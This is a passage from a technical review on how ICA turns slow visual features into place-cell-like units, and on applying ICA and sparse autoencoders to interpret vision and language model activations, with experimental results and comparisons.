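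Unlike the 2007 paper, this one counts fields, using the half-maximum rule and discarding areas of 5 by 5 cm or less. In the cue rotation experiment, 31 of 32 units had exactly one field, a better result than the 75 per cent for grid cells. Discarding small areas makes such a figure easier to reach, but the maps of the selected units also show compact fields. The researchers ran each simulation once, so the paper does not show how much the counts vary between runs. They picked the most similar-looking units for the side-by-side comparisons with real cells, so the histograms of all 32 units are better evidence.

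The 11 silent units on the linear track are harder to interpret. The researchers note that a similar share of the cells in one of the original recordings, 34 per cent, was discarded for inactivity. But ICA gives every unit a variance of 1 on the training data, so the 11 simulated units must have responded to something during training, though the activity maps do not show what.

Removing cards had a more specific effect than just weakening nearby fields. With only one card left, some corners of the square box looked the same, and units that had responded in one corner responded in several, though less strongly. The units encoded the view from a corner rather than the corner itself, and that view identified the corner only while all the cards were in place.

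The researchers explain in a similar way why nearby cards matter most. A nearby card fills more of the rat's field of view, so removing it changes the image more, and the network does not need to measure any distances. Two other observations fit this explanation. Removing the largest card affected the whole population most, and units close to a small card changed less when the rat was facing away from it. Only three units were close enough to a small card to test the effect of facing away.

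In the morphing experiment, the simulated place fields faded gradually between the square and the circle. This result cannot count for or against the model, because the original studies disagree. One group found that the place cells switched abruptly at some point between the two shapes, and another found a gradual change. Schönfeld and Wiskott suggest that a second network with recurrent connections, which the model lacks, could turn the gradual fading into an abrupt switch.

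### Other ways of learning the slow features

Two later studies kept the ICA step and replaced the method that learns the slow features. *Gradient-based Training of Slow Feature Analysis by Differentiable Approximate Whitening* trains a whole neural network at once, whereas the original model trained one layer after another. Schüler and colleagues added a final layer that whitens the outputs using differentiable operations. The error signal can pass back through this layer, so training can adjust every weight to make the final outputs slower.

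The place-cell experiment trained MobileNet, a standard image-processing network, from scratch. A virtual agent with a field of view of only 90 degrees moved through a box with differently textured walls for 250,000 steps. The network learned 16 slow features, and ICA turned them into 16 units that were each active in one part of the box and mostly inactive elsewhere. The localisation therefore does not depend on the polynomial functions or the wide field of view of the original model. The researchers plot the units' responses in 18 directions as well as the averages, which shows that the fields stay in place as the agent turns. As in 2007, they present the units as maps, without kurtosis values or a count of peaks.

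Windolf, Lipshutz and colleagues asked whether a network of neurons could learn slow features in *A biologically plausible neural network for Slow Feature Analysis* (2020). The usual algorithm stores the whole recording and solves an eigenvalue problem, which no known circuit in the brain does. Their network processes one frame at a time, and each connection changes according to quantities available in the two neurons it joins. They stacked it in three layers and trained it on 10,000 frames from RatLab. The top layer produced 32 slow features whose patterns spread across the room, and ICA converted them into 32 units with localised maps.

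The only performance measure for this rat experiment is how slow each layer's outputs became during training, so the evidence for localisation is again a set of pictures. The researchers also averaged each map over eight head directions, which would hide any dependence on heading. They ran the ICA step conventionally, with CuBICA on stored data. Their network makes it more plausible that a brain could learn slow features, but it does not include a biological mechanism for the step that localises them. Competitive learning is one candidate mechanism. When Franzius and colleagues used it in place of ICA in a simulation with more realistic head movements, all 16 of their place units had localised maps.

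## What decides which quantity a unit encodes

An ICA unit is a weighted sum of slow features, so it can respond only to quantities those features already encode. Choices made before the ICA step, such as how many slow features to keep and how the animal moves during training, determine which quantities these are.

### Measuring a mixture

A map of the floor that averages over all headings can hide a dependence on heading. Franzius and colleagues therefore compute two variances for each unit. If $f(r, \varphi)$ is the unit's output at position $r$ and heading $\varphi$, they are

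$$\eta_r = \langle \text{var}_r\, f(r,\varphi) \rangle_\varphi, \qquad \eta_\varphi = \langle \text{var}_\varphi\, f(r,\varphi) \rangle_r .$$

The positional variance $\eta_r$ measures how much a unit's output varies across the floor at a fixed heading, averaged over all headings. The directional variance $\eta_\varphi$ measures how much it varies with heading at a fixed position, averaged over all positions. For units with a total variance of 1, a perfect place unit has $\eta_r = 1$ and $\eta_\varphi = 0$, and a perfect heading unit has $\eta_r = 0$ and $\eta_\varphi = 1$.

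A unit can mix the two quantities in two ways. Any output is the sum of a part that depends only on position, a part that depends only on heading, and a remainder that depends on the combination. If position and heading are independent, the remainder counts towards both measures, so

$$\eta_r + \eta_\varphi = 1 + C,$$

where $C$ is the variance of the remainder. A unit that simply adds a place response to a heading response has a sum of 1. A unit that is on in one tenth of the floor, and there only for a quarter of all headings, scores 0.92 and 0.77.

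ICA should separate an additive mixture, because adding independent signals makes the result more Gaussian. The second kind of mixture, however, is sparser than a pure place unit. The on-off unit in the example has an excess kurtosis of 35, compared with 5.1 for a unit that is on in the same tenth of the floor at every heading. ICA would tend to favour the sparser unit if the slow features included the products of position and heading needed to build it.

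In *Model of the hippocampal formation explains the coexistence of grid cells and place cells* (2008), some of the model's inputs did not depend on direction, and others did not depend on position. After a decorrelation step, many units responded to both quantities. A further step separated the quantities cleanly, producing units that responded to places and units that responded only to direction. The paper attributes this to some of the inputs carrying explicit directional information, which gave them different statistics from the rest.

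ICA cannot remove a dependence on heading from the set as a whole. Like the delta value, $\eta_\varphi$ is an average of squares, so a rotation preserves its sum over all units. If the slow features have a total directional variance of 2, the ICA units do too, whether it is concentrated in two units or spread over 16. If the total is zero, no unit depends on heading.

Schönfeld and Wiskott use another measure, directional consistency, which is the average correlation between a unit's maps at eight fixed headings and its mean map. Correlation ignores the strength of a response, so a unit that responds half as strongly when the rat faces south can have a perfect score even though its directional variance is above zero.

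### How many slow features to keep

The best evidence comes from the simulation with more realistic head movements, in which Franzius and colleagues replaced ICA with competitive learning. The rat's head stayed within 90 degrees of its direction of travel, and the relative rotational speed was 0.6. The researchers trained 16 place units on the 16 slowest features. Only the last of these depended noticeably on heading, and the units scored close to the ideal values for place units. A second group of eight units, trained on eight slow features, encoded heading.

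(The formula for independent movements predicts that heading would already be the second and third feature at this speed. Tying the head to the body probably makes the rat turn more than the setting suggests, because it has to turn whenever it reaches a wall.)

The researchers then doubled the number of units and the number of slow features in separate runs.

| Change | Place group | Heading group | Effect |
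|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as many units | 16 features, 32 units | 8 features, 16 units | Similar scores, denser coverage |
| Twice as many slow features | 32 features, 16 units | 16 features, 8 units | Many units depended on both position and heading |

The additional features varied faster and tended to depend on both place and heading. With them, the units covered the whole range from encoding only place to encoding only heading, although most units in each group still encoded their original quantity more strongly.

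Competitive learning made it possible to vary the number of units and the number of features separately. ICA returns one unit per feature, so going from 16 units to 32 also means adding 16 faster-varying features. The mixing should also occur with ICA because it comes from the features, and Franzius and colleagues found no qualitative difference between the two methods elsewhere.

No fixed cutoff on the number of slow features reliably excludes those that depend on heading. In the main place simulation, where the rat turned its head much faster, none of the first 32 features depended on heading. In a simulated pair of rooms that Lange and colleagues used, the fourth feature did. *Robot Navigation using Reinforcement Learning and Slow Feature Analysis* advises against using the higher features for place units, because the first one that depends on heading can mix with equally slow position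 features. This mixing happens within SFA, before ICA begins.

Keeping more features also eventually adds noise. Seabrook and Wiskott note that in real applications only the slowest and fastest outputs are highly predictable, and most of those in between resemble noise. But keeping too few features makes the fields broad.

### What the network can compute

The network must also be able to compute the features that the theory predicts. Without the quadratic expansion, each output is only a weighted sum of pixel values. The place simulation of Franzius and colleagues then missed every second feature, and most of its ICA units had more than one peak. A unit with two fields may therefore reflect a missing feature rather than a real similarity between the two places. The heading simulation was less affected and still found seven of the eight optimal features.

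Heading is probably easier for a linear network to encode because turning shifts a panoramic image sideways, and a fixed pattern of weights can track that shift. The linear simulations matched the theory only with a wide field of view. Passing random mixtures of the inputs through S-shaped functions also worked in place of the quadratic nonlinearity.

A robot experiment shows that an overly simple network can make a place code depend on heading. In *Bio-inspired visual self-localization in real world scenarios using Slow Feature Analysis*, Metka, Franzius and Bauer-Wersing (2018) trained a four-layer SFA network on panoramic images to produce features that did not vary with heading. They used its eight slowest features without ICA. When the network received only part of each panorama at a time, the directional variance of its features rose, and so did the error in estimating the robot's position.

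The researchers suspected that the narrower views required more complex functions, so they replaced the quadratic expansion with a cubic one and trained every node separately. In simulation, a network given half the panorama then located the robot about as well as the original network did with 90 to 100 per cent of it. The same changes did not help on outdoor recordings. Franzius and colleagues had found no dependence on the width of the view between 60 and 320 degrees, but only in rooms with enough visual detail. Narrow views of a garden may be harder to tell apart.

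### How the animal moves

Movement during training can make a place unit specific to one direction of travel. This happened to most ICA units on the narrow track. It also happened in Schönfeld and Wiskott's rhombus experiment, where the virtual rat followed a fixed path in both directions in an open arena, so the track's shape is unlikely to be the cause. In the rhombus experiment, 24 of the 32 units had a clear field in only one direction, though eight of these also showed unstructured activity in the other. Directional consistency was mostly near zero, whereas it was close to 1 after random exploration of a round arena.

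The theory predicts that place cells will depend less on direction in a rat that turns round more often in the middle of a track. Franzius and colleagues acknowledge a possible counterexample. In a plus-shaped maze, other researchers found direction-specific place cells at the centre, where rats turn more than in the arms. However, the model depends on turning speed relative to walking speed, which that study did not measure.

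An experimenter can also change the effective movement without changing the animal's path. Learning-rate adaptation gives less weight to periods when an unwanted quantity changes quickly. In SFA, this means replacing the matrix of squared changes $\langle \dot z \dot z^T \rangle_t$ with

$$A_w = \langle w(t)\, \dot z \dot z^T \rangle_t ,$$

where $z$ is the expanded signal, as before, and $w(t)$ is small during fast turns. Heading then counts as slower than it really was. Franzius and colleagues used this method to train the heading group on the same kind of movement that produced the place group. They suggest that a real rat could take the necessary signal from its sense of balance.

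The remedy was only partial. The seventh and eighth features of the heading group still depended clearly on position, whereas in the original heading simulation no feature did so before the 15th. The remedy also fails if the rat hardly ever moves quickly without turning, because there is then little suitable data to emphasise.

Lange and colleagues recommend the same weighting for artificial jumps, such as a heading that flips when a simulated agent bounces off a wall, because a few very large changes can distort all the features. The weighting is hard to use when an agent has only a few discrete actions. Their agent could turn by 15 degrees or take one step, and under a random policy it alternated between these actions so often that the weights averaged out.

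Metka and colleagues added turns that the robot never made. Shifting a panoramic image sideways is equivalent to turning the camera, so they shifted each image by five pixels at a time until it had gone full circle. In simulation, the resulting features had a positional variance close to 1 and a directional variance ranging from 0.00 for the slowest feature to 0.17 for the eighth. Outdoors, they also moved the centre of each image at random by up to five pixels, which made the features less sensitive to the robot's tilt on rough ground. In both cases, the features became less sensitive to a quantity because the researchers had made it change quickly in the training sequence.

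### Places that look the same

SFA and ICA compute their outputs from a single image. If two places produce the same image, every slow feature has the same value in both. Rotating the features only produces weighted sums of them, so no rotation can distinguish the two places.

Lange and colleagues tested SFA in two connected rooms with identical wall textures. The views differed only in a distant skyscraper, which was visible from some positions. The slow features had the same pattern in both rooms, so ICA units built from them would also repeat. In a second environment, four rooms with the same symmetrical layout had walls of different colours, and the pattern no longer repeated from room to room.

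Slow features can distinguish places that differ only in a small visual detail. They distinguished the arms of a star-shaped maze that looked alike except for the angles at which the walls cut the floor's checkerboard pattern. But a unit that depends on such a detail may lose its single field if the floor changes. In symmetrical rooms, a narrow field of view makes a unit's field more likely to repeat, because each image contains fewer details that could break the symmetry.

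### Lighting and room identity

A changing environment adds quantities to the configuration, and any that change no faster than position can enter the slow features. Franzius and colleagues point out that ICA then localises the units in these quantities too. For example, a unit might respond in one corner of a garden only when the sun is low. Someone who tested it at a single time of day would see either an ordinary place unit or no response.

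Room identity changes particularly slowly if the rat rarely moves between rooms. With $n$ rooms, at most $n-1$ uncorrelated slow features can encode the room alone, because a function that is constant within each room has $n$ free values and the zero-mean constraint removes one. Later features encode position and room together. After the sparse step, many units respond in only one room. The less sparse units respond in a few rooms, and their fields in different rooms may be unrelated. A similar effect in real place cells is called remapping. Franzius and colleagues describe these results without publishing the simulations, so the evidence is weaker here than for the number of features.

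These multi-room units arise when a single training run includes all the rooms. Schönfeld and Wiskott warn in *RatLab* that training a network later in a second room usually destroys its code for the first. When that happens, a unit's label from the first room no longer applies, even though the unit keeps its number.

Changes in lighting are a practical problem for outdoor robots. Haris (2023), in *Visual Localization and Mapping in Seasonally Changing Outdoor Environments*, reports that earlier SFA models could locate a robot outdoors for minutes to hours but not over long periods. Metka, in *Robust Visual Self-localization and Navigation in Outdoor Environments Using Slow Feature Analysis*, addresses this by reordering the training images, and Haris does the same. When the robot returns to a place under different conditions, the method inserts the earlier images of that place next to the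 later ones. Lighting then changes abruptly in the training sequence while position stays the same, so SFA favours features that do not depend on lighting.

This remedy requires a person to decide, or a program to detect, which images show the same place. The result is the slowest quantity after a deliberate choice of what should count as fast, rather than simply the slowest quantity in the original video.

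### Paths that do not cross

With too little training data, a slow feature may encode progress along the training path instead of position. Seabrook and Wiskott repeat an earlier result about the slowest signals that satisfy the SFA constraints if one ignores the input altogether. For a recording of length $T$, they are

$$y_j(t) = \sqrt{2}\,\cos\!\left(\frac{j\pi t}{T}\right).$$

The slowest possible outputs are cosines of time, which have the same form as the slow features of a straight track. If the network is flexible enough to distinguish every frame, SFA can approach these cosines whatever the video shows. ICA would then produce units that each respond during one stretch of the recording. On a path that never crosses itself, each stretch is also a single part of the floor, so these units would appear to encode place very well until they were tested on another route.

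Crossings in the training path prevent this overfitting, because the network receives nearly the same image at two distant times and must give nearly the same output. Franzius and colleagues saw the overfitting when the training path was short and had too few crossings. Metka and colleagues compared two training paths in an indoor area of about 4 by 4 metres. The mean position error was 21 cm after a path with wide curves and 13 cm after one with turns on the spot, more crossings and denser coverage. The test routes also differed, so the crossings may not explain the whole improvement. Metka and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for roads and other routes that never cross.

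Poor coverage during testing can also make unchanged units appear to change. Schönfeld and Wiskott trained a network fully, froze it and then mapped three place units using the path of a rat that explored for eight minutes. During that time, one field seemed to grow, another seemed to split and move, and a third seemed to lose additional firing locations. These changes appeared because the rat had not yet visited enough of the arena.

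### Before labelling a unit

The following checks need access to the slow features and a way of testing the unit outside its training data.

1. Compute $\eta_r$ and $\eta_\varphi$ for the slow features as well as for the unit, and find the first feature that depends on an unwanted quantity. Do the same for any other quantity that varied during training, such as lighting.
2. Repeat the ICA step with half as many slow features, and with twice as many. If the unit's preferred quantity changes, and not just the size of its field, the label depends on that choice.
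3. If the unit has several fields, compare the images at their peaks. Similar images point to visual ambiguity. If the images differ, check for missing slow features, a network that is too simple, or a poor ICA solution.
4. Map the unit at several fixed headings, and in both directions along any habitual route, before averaging.
5. Test it on a new path that covers the whole area, and at another time of day if the recording comes from outdoors.
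6. Include the conditions in the label. "North-east corner of this room, at any heading, in daylight" is a claim that someone else can check.

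## The same step applied to the activations of large trained networks

ICA works on any set of signals, so researchers can also apply it to neural networks that were not trained to produce slow features. They usually apply it to a network's activations, the numbers that a layer computes for a given image or piece of text. A list of activations that represents a whole image or word is called an embedding. These lists typically have a few hundred to a few thousand entries, and a single entry is often as hard to interpret as a single slow feature.

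### What changes without slow features

Unlike slow features, activations are not white, so whitening has to come first. If $x$ is an activation vector minus its mean, the components are

$$u = Q W x,$$

where $W$ whitens and $Q$ rotates. The rows of $QW$ contain the weights that compute each component. The direction in which the activations move when a component's value rises is a column of the inverse, $(QW)^{-1}$. For slow features the two coincide, because the inverse of a rotation is its transpose. For activations they generally differ, and anyone who wants to delete a component from a network needs the columns of the inverse.

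Whitening also gives every direction the same variance, including those that barely vary and may be mostly noise. In the rat model, ICA started from 16 features already selected for slowness.

Activations also often have heavy tails, with a few inputs producing extreme values. A search for non-Gaussian directions can find ones that describe those few inputs.

The biggest change is that nobody knows the configuration behind the inputs. A place unit has a map, and the half-maximum test counts the peaks on it. Photographs and sentences have no such map, so "localised" here means that a component responds strongly only to a narrow set of inputs with something in common. Kurtosis still measures how rare the strong responses are, but someone has to judge whether the inputs that produce them belong together. Researchers call a component monosemantic if it responds to one kind of thing, and polysemantic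 if it responds to unrelated things, such as butterflies and screwdrivers. A polysemantic component is the counterpart of a place unit with two fields.

The argument for single peaks does not apply to trained networks either, because it relies on smooth waves across a known range. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the sparse components of a trained network are readable.

### Image and image–text models

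In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) applied ICA to the first two layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier. They recorded the activations at one random position in each of a million images and extracted 16 components. They then generated artificial images for points along each component to see what changed from one end to the other. Based on earlier work on single neurons, they expected to find seven properties, including the frequency and angle of stripes and the contrast between green and red. ICA found all seven in both layers, while principal component analysis missed two in the first layer and one in the second.

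The researchers matched components to properties by eye, and they warn that people notice the changes they expect to see. These components also differ from place units. If stripe frequency rises steadily from one end of a component to the other, the component resembles a slow feature whose value rises from one wall to the other.

Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, looked for sparse components. They ran 100,000 photographs, 100 from each of 1,000 classes, through five image models and took the embeddings from the layer before the last. They then used FastICA to turn each model's embeddings into components and paired these across models by correlation. The pairs matched well, and many image components also had counterparts in word embeddings from a separate text model, while principal components matched less well.

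For word embeddings with 300 dimensions, they also measured how clearly an unrelated word stands out from a component's five top words. ICA scored 1.57, varimax 1.26, principal component analysis 1.13, and a whitening method that does not search for sparse axes 1.04. They did not run this test on the image components, where the evidence is correlations and heat maps, which show only a few top classes per component.

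A translation experiment by the same researchers shows what whitening contributes. When they used a rotation to align English word embeddings with those of five other languages, they found the right translation 85 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell to 19 per cent when they first distorted each set of embeddings with random rotations and scalings. Matching ICA components was only about 19 per cent accurate without the distortion, but the distortion hardly changed its accuracy, because whitening cancels any invertible linear change.

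In later work on text, *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings* (2024) describes ICA components of word embeddings as sparser than principal components but only approximately independent, much like place units that each cover part of a room. *Transforming Hidden States into Binary Semantic Features* (2024) instead models a word's meaning as a set of independent on–off properties, which ICA is supposed to recover.

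*Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses varimax, a close relative of ICA, to study image embeddings from CLIP, a model that places images and captions in one shared space. The paper first tests whether the embeddings have preferred axes, by comparing the average absolute kurtosis of their main directions of variation before and after rotating every image's values at random. Embeddings of ordinary photographs differed clearly from their rotated versions, but embeddings of 10,000 images of pure noise did not (p = 0.62), so CLIP does not create such axes for every input. The noise images are a weak control, however, because they all look much alike and CLIP's responses to them may vary too little to reveal any structure.

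The researchers then rotated the 50 strongest directions with varimax. One component, which they picked by hand, responded to butterflies feeding on flowers, while the unrotated counterpart mixed furniture with animals. They describe another component, drawn at random, as screws. The captions that best fit it mention drumsticks, bassoon reeds, pencils and screwdrivers, so "long thin objects" might be a better label.

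The rotated components were also useful for editing the embeddings. In a bird classification task where the background is misleading, CLIP classified 38.1 per cent of images correctly in its worst group. Deleting the components that encoded backgrounds raised this to 60.7 per cent. Rebuilding the embeddings from all 50 components gave 39.0 per cent, so the improvement came from the deletion. On a set of celebrity portraits, the same procedure gained less than one percentage point.

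### Sparse autoencoders and overcomplete dictionaries

Most recent work of this kind uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead of ICA. An SAE computes a list of features $z$ from an activation vector $x$ and then rebuilds the vector from them:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the features, so only a few are active for each input. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, called decoder directions, form the dictionary. It is usually overcomplete, with many more directions than $x$ has entries. For example, *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) expands 768 activations of an aircraft classifier into 8,192 features.

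The extra directions are there because, according to the superposition hypothesis, networks store more features than they have dimensions. ICA returns at most one component per dimension, so it could not recover them all. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that networks can store features this way if only a few are active at a time, and that an overcomplete sparse code is then the natural way to recover them.

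A small example shows how ICA fails in this situation. Suppose that three features share a two-dimensional activation space. Their directions are 120 degrees apart, each feature is active with probability $p$, and no two are ever active together. An output at angle $\theta$ to the first feature then has

$$\langle u^2 \rangle = p \sum_{k=0}^{2} \cos^2(\theta - 120^\circ k) = \tfrac{3}{2}p, \qquad \langle u^4 \rangle = p \sum_{k=0}^{2} \cos^4(\theta - 120^\circ k) = \tfrac{9}{8}p .$$

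Neither depends on $\theta$, so the excess kurtosis is $1/(2p) - 3$ in every direction. For features that are each active 1 per cent of the time, it is 47. Every rotation looks very sparse, but kurtosis cannot distinguish between them, and none separates the three features. CuBICA's criterion is also the same for every rotation. An SAE with three directions can separate the features. When the first feature is active, the projections onto the three directions are 1, −½ and −½, and ReLU removes the negative ones.

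*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) stresses that the researcher chooses the width of a dictionary, while the true number of features is unknown, so a wide dictionary does not prove that a network has many features. A single feature can also respond to more than one part of an object. Some of Sharma's features responded to recognisable parts such as biplane struts or fuselage windows, but one responded mainly to the rear landing gear of the Boeing 737 and also to the area around its engines.

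*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies SAEs to two larger vision models, CLIP and DINOv2, the second of which was trained on images alone. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses a second image model to score each feature and reports that the best scores rise as the dictionary gets wider, but having more features also gives more chances of a high top score. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) finds that the second model inflates this score if its embeddings are bunched in a few directions.

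Direct comparisons of ICA and SAEs on vision models seem scarce, so the evidence on which works better comes mainly from language models. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) concluded that SAE features were easier to explain and more monosemantic than those of comparable methods. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) summarise this early work as finding that ICA features were no more interpretable than SAE features. They suggest this may be because classical ICA assumes that there are as many sources as dimensions and that the sources are independent.

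The limit on the number of components is a more serious problem than the assumption of independence. ICA found place units in slow visual features even though those units were far from independent, so dependence alone does not necessarily ruin the result.

### Making ICA converge on language models

Liu and Han propose a different explanation, that the standard FastICA program used in the earlier comparison works poorly on language-model activations. Their workflow, ICA Lens, changes how the algorithm runs but not its objective. They tested it on three small models: GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base.

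A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to this vector. Liu and Han sampled one million of these vectors per layer from a general collection of texts. They also analysed the models' token embeddings, which do not depend on context.

The workflow makes three changes.

1. Row normalisation divides each activation vector by its length before whitening. A few tokens have extremely long vectors, and this step stops them from dominating the fit. It also discards whatever information the length contained.
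2. A softer convergence rule accepts a fit when 95 per cent of the components have settled, whereas the usual, strict rule waits for all of them. The workflow keeps the unsettled components but marks them as unstable.
3. If a layer fails even the softer rule, the program halves the number of components and tries again, down to a minimum of 16. It begins with one component per dimension.

The table shows how many of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers gave an acceptable fit.

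| Activation vectors | Strict rule, raw | Strict rule, normalised | Softer rule, raw | Softer rule, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 100,000 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 million | 2 | 8 | 6 | 10 |

With a million vectors, the two changes together raised the number of usable layers from 2 to 10 and cut the total number of iterations by about a fifth. Normalisation did not change the number of usable layers at 100,000 vectors, so its benefit is less consistent than it appears in the last row. The explanation is still plausible, because a method that fails on 10 of 12 layers can hardly be judged fairly.

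The fitted components had much higher kurtosis than random directions, and higher kurtosis than the decoder directions of publicly available SAEs. This confirms that the algorithm found strongly non-Gaussian directions, as it was designed to. It does not show that ICA outputs are sparser than SAE features, because Liu and Han projected activations linearly onto the decoder directions, without using the encoder and its ReLU.

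### What the components respond to

To test whether people can interpret the components, Liu and Han drew 50 at random from each model. An annotator studied the texts that produced the strongest responses, proposed a label, and wrote new sentences to test it. One GPT-2 component labelled "gaming language" responded strongly to advice about when to fight a dragon, ranking first among all components at that point. It ranked 634th in a matching sentence about when to leave a dinner.

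| Model | High confidence | Medium | Low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 44 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 43 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 40 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 127 | 8 | 7 | 8 |

Of the 150 components, 127 received a high-confidence label and 8 remained unclear. In a second audit, another expert wrote new test sentences for each of the 127 and found 121 labels supported, 6 partly supported and none wrong. The audit also made many labels narrower. For example, "Scientific research, citation" became the full stop at the end of a title in a reference list.

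These numbers are high, and random sampling makes them more convincing than a gallery of good examples. But they somewhat overstate how readable ICA components are. The sample contained only components that had converged, and the annotators labelled only the side of each component with the strongest response, although its positive and negative values can correspond to different things. The second expert also saw the original labels. Most importantly, Liu and Han did not test SAE features or random directions the same way, so the audit shows that ICA components are usually readable, but not that they are more readable than the alternatives.

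About two thirds of the components respond to a word, a short phrase or a surface form such as words containing the letter Z. Others respond to a topic, a type of document or a repetition of something much earlier in the text. Some of these stay active over a stretch of text. One GPT-2 component responds to "bank" in a sentence about withdrawing money and stays active through "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash". FastICA ignores token order, so it can't select for slow signals, and this persistence must come from the model's activations.

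A single word usually activates several components at once. Liu and Han followed the word "bank" through a paragraph that uses it twice for a financial institution and twice for the edge of a river. All four occurrences have the same token embedding, and no single component separates the two senses in later layers. There, the first river bank activates components for water, places and sitting, while the financial ones activate components for money and companies. The second river bank still looks largely financial, because the model has not yet processed the words that reveal its meaning.

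### Why sparser components are easier to label

Earlier work on SAEs found that features with higher kurtosis get better scores from automatic labelling programs. To find out why, Liu and Han measured how much text each component needs.

For each component, they collected the tokens where its response has the same sign as its strongest response and is more than half as large, usually about 20 tokens. This resembles the half-maximum rule for place fields. For each of these tokens, they gave the model only the token itself, then the token and the one before it, and so on up to 11 tokens. They stopped when the component was again among the 15 strongest and had the right sign. The component's effective receptive field is the average context length over all the examples.

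Components with higher kurtosis needed less context, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models. A GPT-2 component for the word "after" had a kurtosis of 298 and needed only that one token. A Gemma component for references to one of two recently mentioned alternatives had a kurtosis of 9.8 and needed more than eight tokens on average.

This gives a simple reason why sparse units are easier to label. If one word activates a component, that word appears in every top example, and an annotator sees the pattern at once. If the component depends on something several sentences back, the top examples may look unrelated. High kurtosis may therefore indicate how easy a pattern is to spot more than how important it is to the model. Most components in early layers need little context. The components that need the most context are often most common in the middle layers, and a search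 limited to the sparsest components would tend to miss them.

The relationship is only moderate, as a correlation of −0.5 accounts for about a quarter of the variation in rank. A Gemma component for the word "get" has a kurtosis of 4.4 but needs only one token, while an unclear component that responds to certain apostrophes has a kurtosis of 75 and needs 11 tokens or more.

Very low kurtosis is a better warning sign that a component will be hard to interpret. Six of the eight unclear components in the audit scored 1.2 or less, whereas almost all of those with high-confidence labels scored above 2. ICA has little information to use when an output looks nearly Gaussian, and people apparently find such outputs hard to interpret too.

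### How ICA compares with SAEs

Liu and Han compared the methods on two tests from SAEBench, a set of benchmarks for SAEs. The first, sparse probing, picks the $k$ features that best separate texts about a concept, such as news about world affairs, from other texts. It then trains a linear classifier on those features alone and measures its accuracy on new texts. Because ICA components can be negative, Liu and Han split each one into a positive and a negative half.

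This test suits the question because a linear classifier limited to a few features does better when each feature carries more of the concept, while ICA's rotation doesn't help an unrestricted linear classifier.

On average across eight datasets and two layers per model, ICA came close to the public SAEs and consistently beat principal component analysis. It also beat ITDA, a method that builds a dictionary with very little training. On one layer of Gemma, SAEs with smaller dictionaries did worse than ICA, so ICA's results are not simply due to having fewer features to choose from.

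The other test, targeted probe perturbation, checks whether deleting features affects only the intended concept. It trains a classifier for each class of text, removes the $N$ features most tied to one class, and measures how much more that class's classifier degrades than the others. ICA did better than the public SAEs when $N$ was small or moderate, but the SAEs caught up and sometimes overtook it at larger $N$. The researchers note that the same $N$ is a much larger share of ICA's smaller feature set, which makes it hard to avoid affecting other classes. They also caution that the score is sensitive to the benchmark's settings.

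ICA and SAEs partly find the same directions. For each ICA component, Liu and Han found the SAE decoder direction with the highest absolute cosine similarity to it, where 1 means the same line and 0 means perpendicular. In the random sample, the median was between 0.42 and 0.44 in all three models, and the best matches reached 0.68 to 0.75. The typical match is well above chance but far from exact, since the nearest of 30,000 random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.15. The worst match in GPT-2, at 0.10, was no better than chance, and the matched SAE feature was inactive on the text that most activated the ICA component.

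In the sentence about withdrawing money, most SAE features peak at one word, while several ICA components vary more gradually over neighbouring words. This is only one sentence, but the pattern is consistent with how the methods work. SAE training penalises every active feature, but the SAE can use a separate feature for each detail, whereas ICA has to describe everything with a few hundred or a few thousand components, so its components can be expected to be broader.

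Barez and colleagues leave open whether ICA is only a simple baseline or a method with unused potential. ICA Lens partly answers this by showing that better fitting brings ICA close to public SAEs on tasks that need a few features. Better fitting does not remove the limit on the number of components, so if a network stores many more features than it has dimensions, most of those features cannot have their own ICA component. A random sample of components can show how readable they are, but not which features are missing.

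The main argument for ICA is therefore that it needs less computing power and data. Liu and Han report that training Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, took more than 20 per cent as much computing power as training GPT-3, and that each SAE used at least 4 billion tokens. They fitted ICA to one million activation vectors per layer. They recommend ICA as a first look at a model, which can show where a larger dictionary would be worth training. They also suggest trying overcomplete versions of ICA, which could find more components than there are dimensions but would need more than a rotation to do so.

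## Whether the components are unique and reproducible

A label for a component is of little use if a second analysis of the same network, or of another recording of the same room, produces different components. This can happen because several sets of components fit the data equally well, because the algorithm had too little data, or because it stopped at a poor solution.

More data solves only the second problem. Statisticians call a model identifiable if different parameter values always produce different distributions of data. In *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) give the example of a program that simulates a coin toss by drawing a number from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and showing heads if the number is zero or more. The chance of heads depends only on $\mu/\sigma$, so we can't determine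 $\mu$ and $\sigma$ separately from any number of tosses.

### The guarantee for linear ICA

In linear ICA, the data determine the sources up to order, sign and scale if the sources are independent, at most one is Gaussian, and the mixing matrix is invertible. Researchers usually credit this result to Pierre Comon's 1994 work, although Darmois and Skitovich had proved the underlying theorem in the 1950s.

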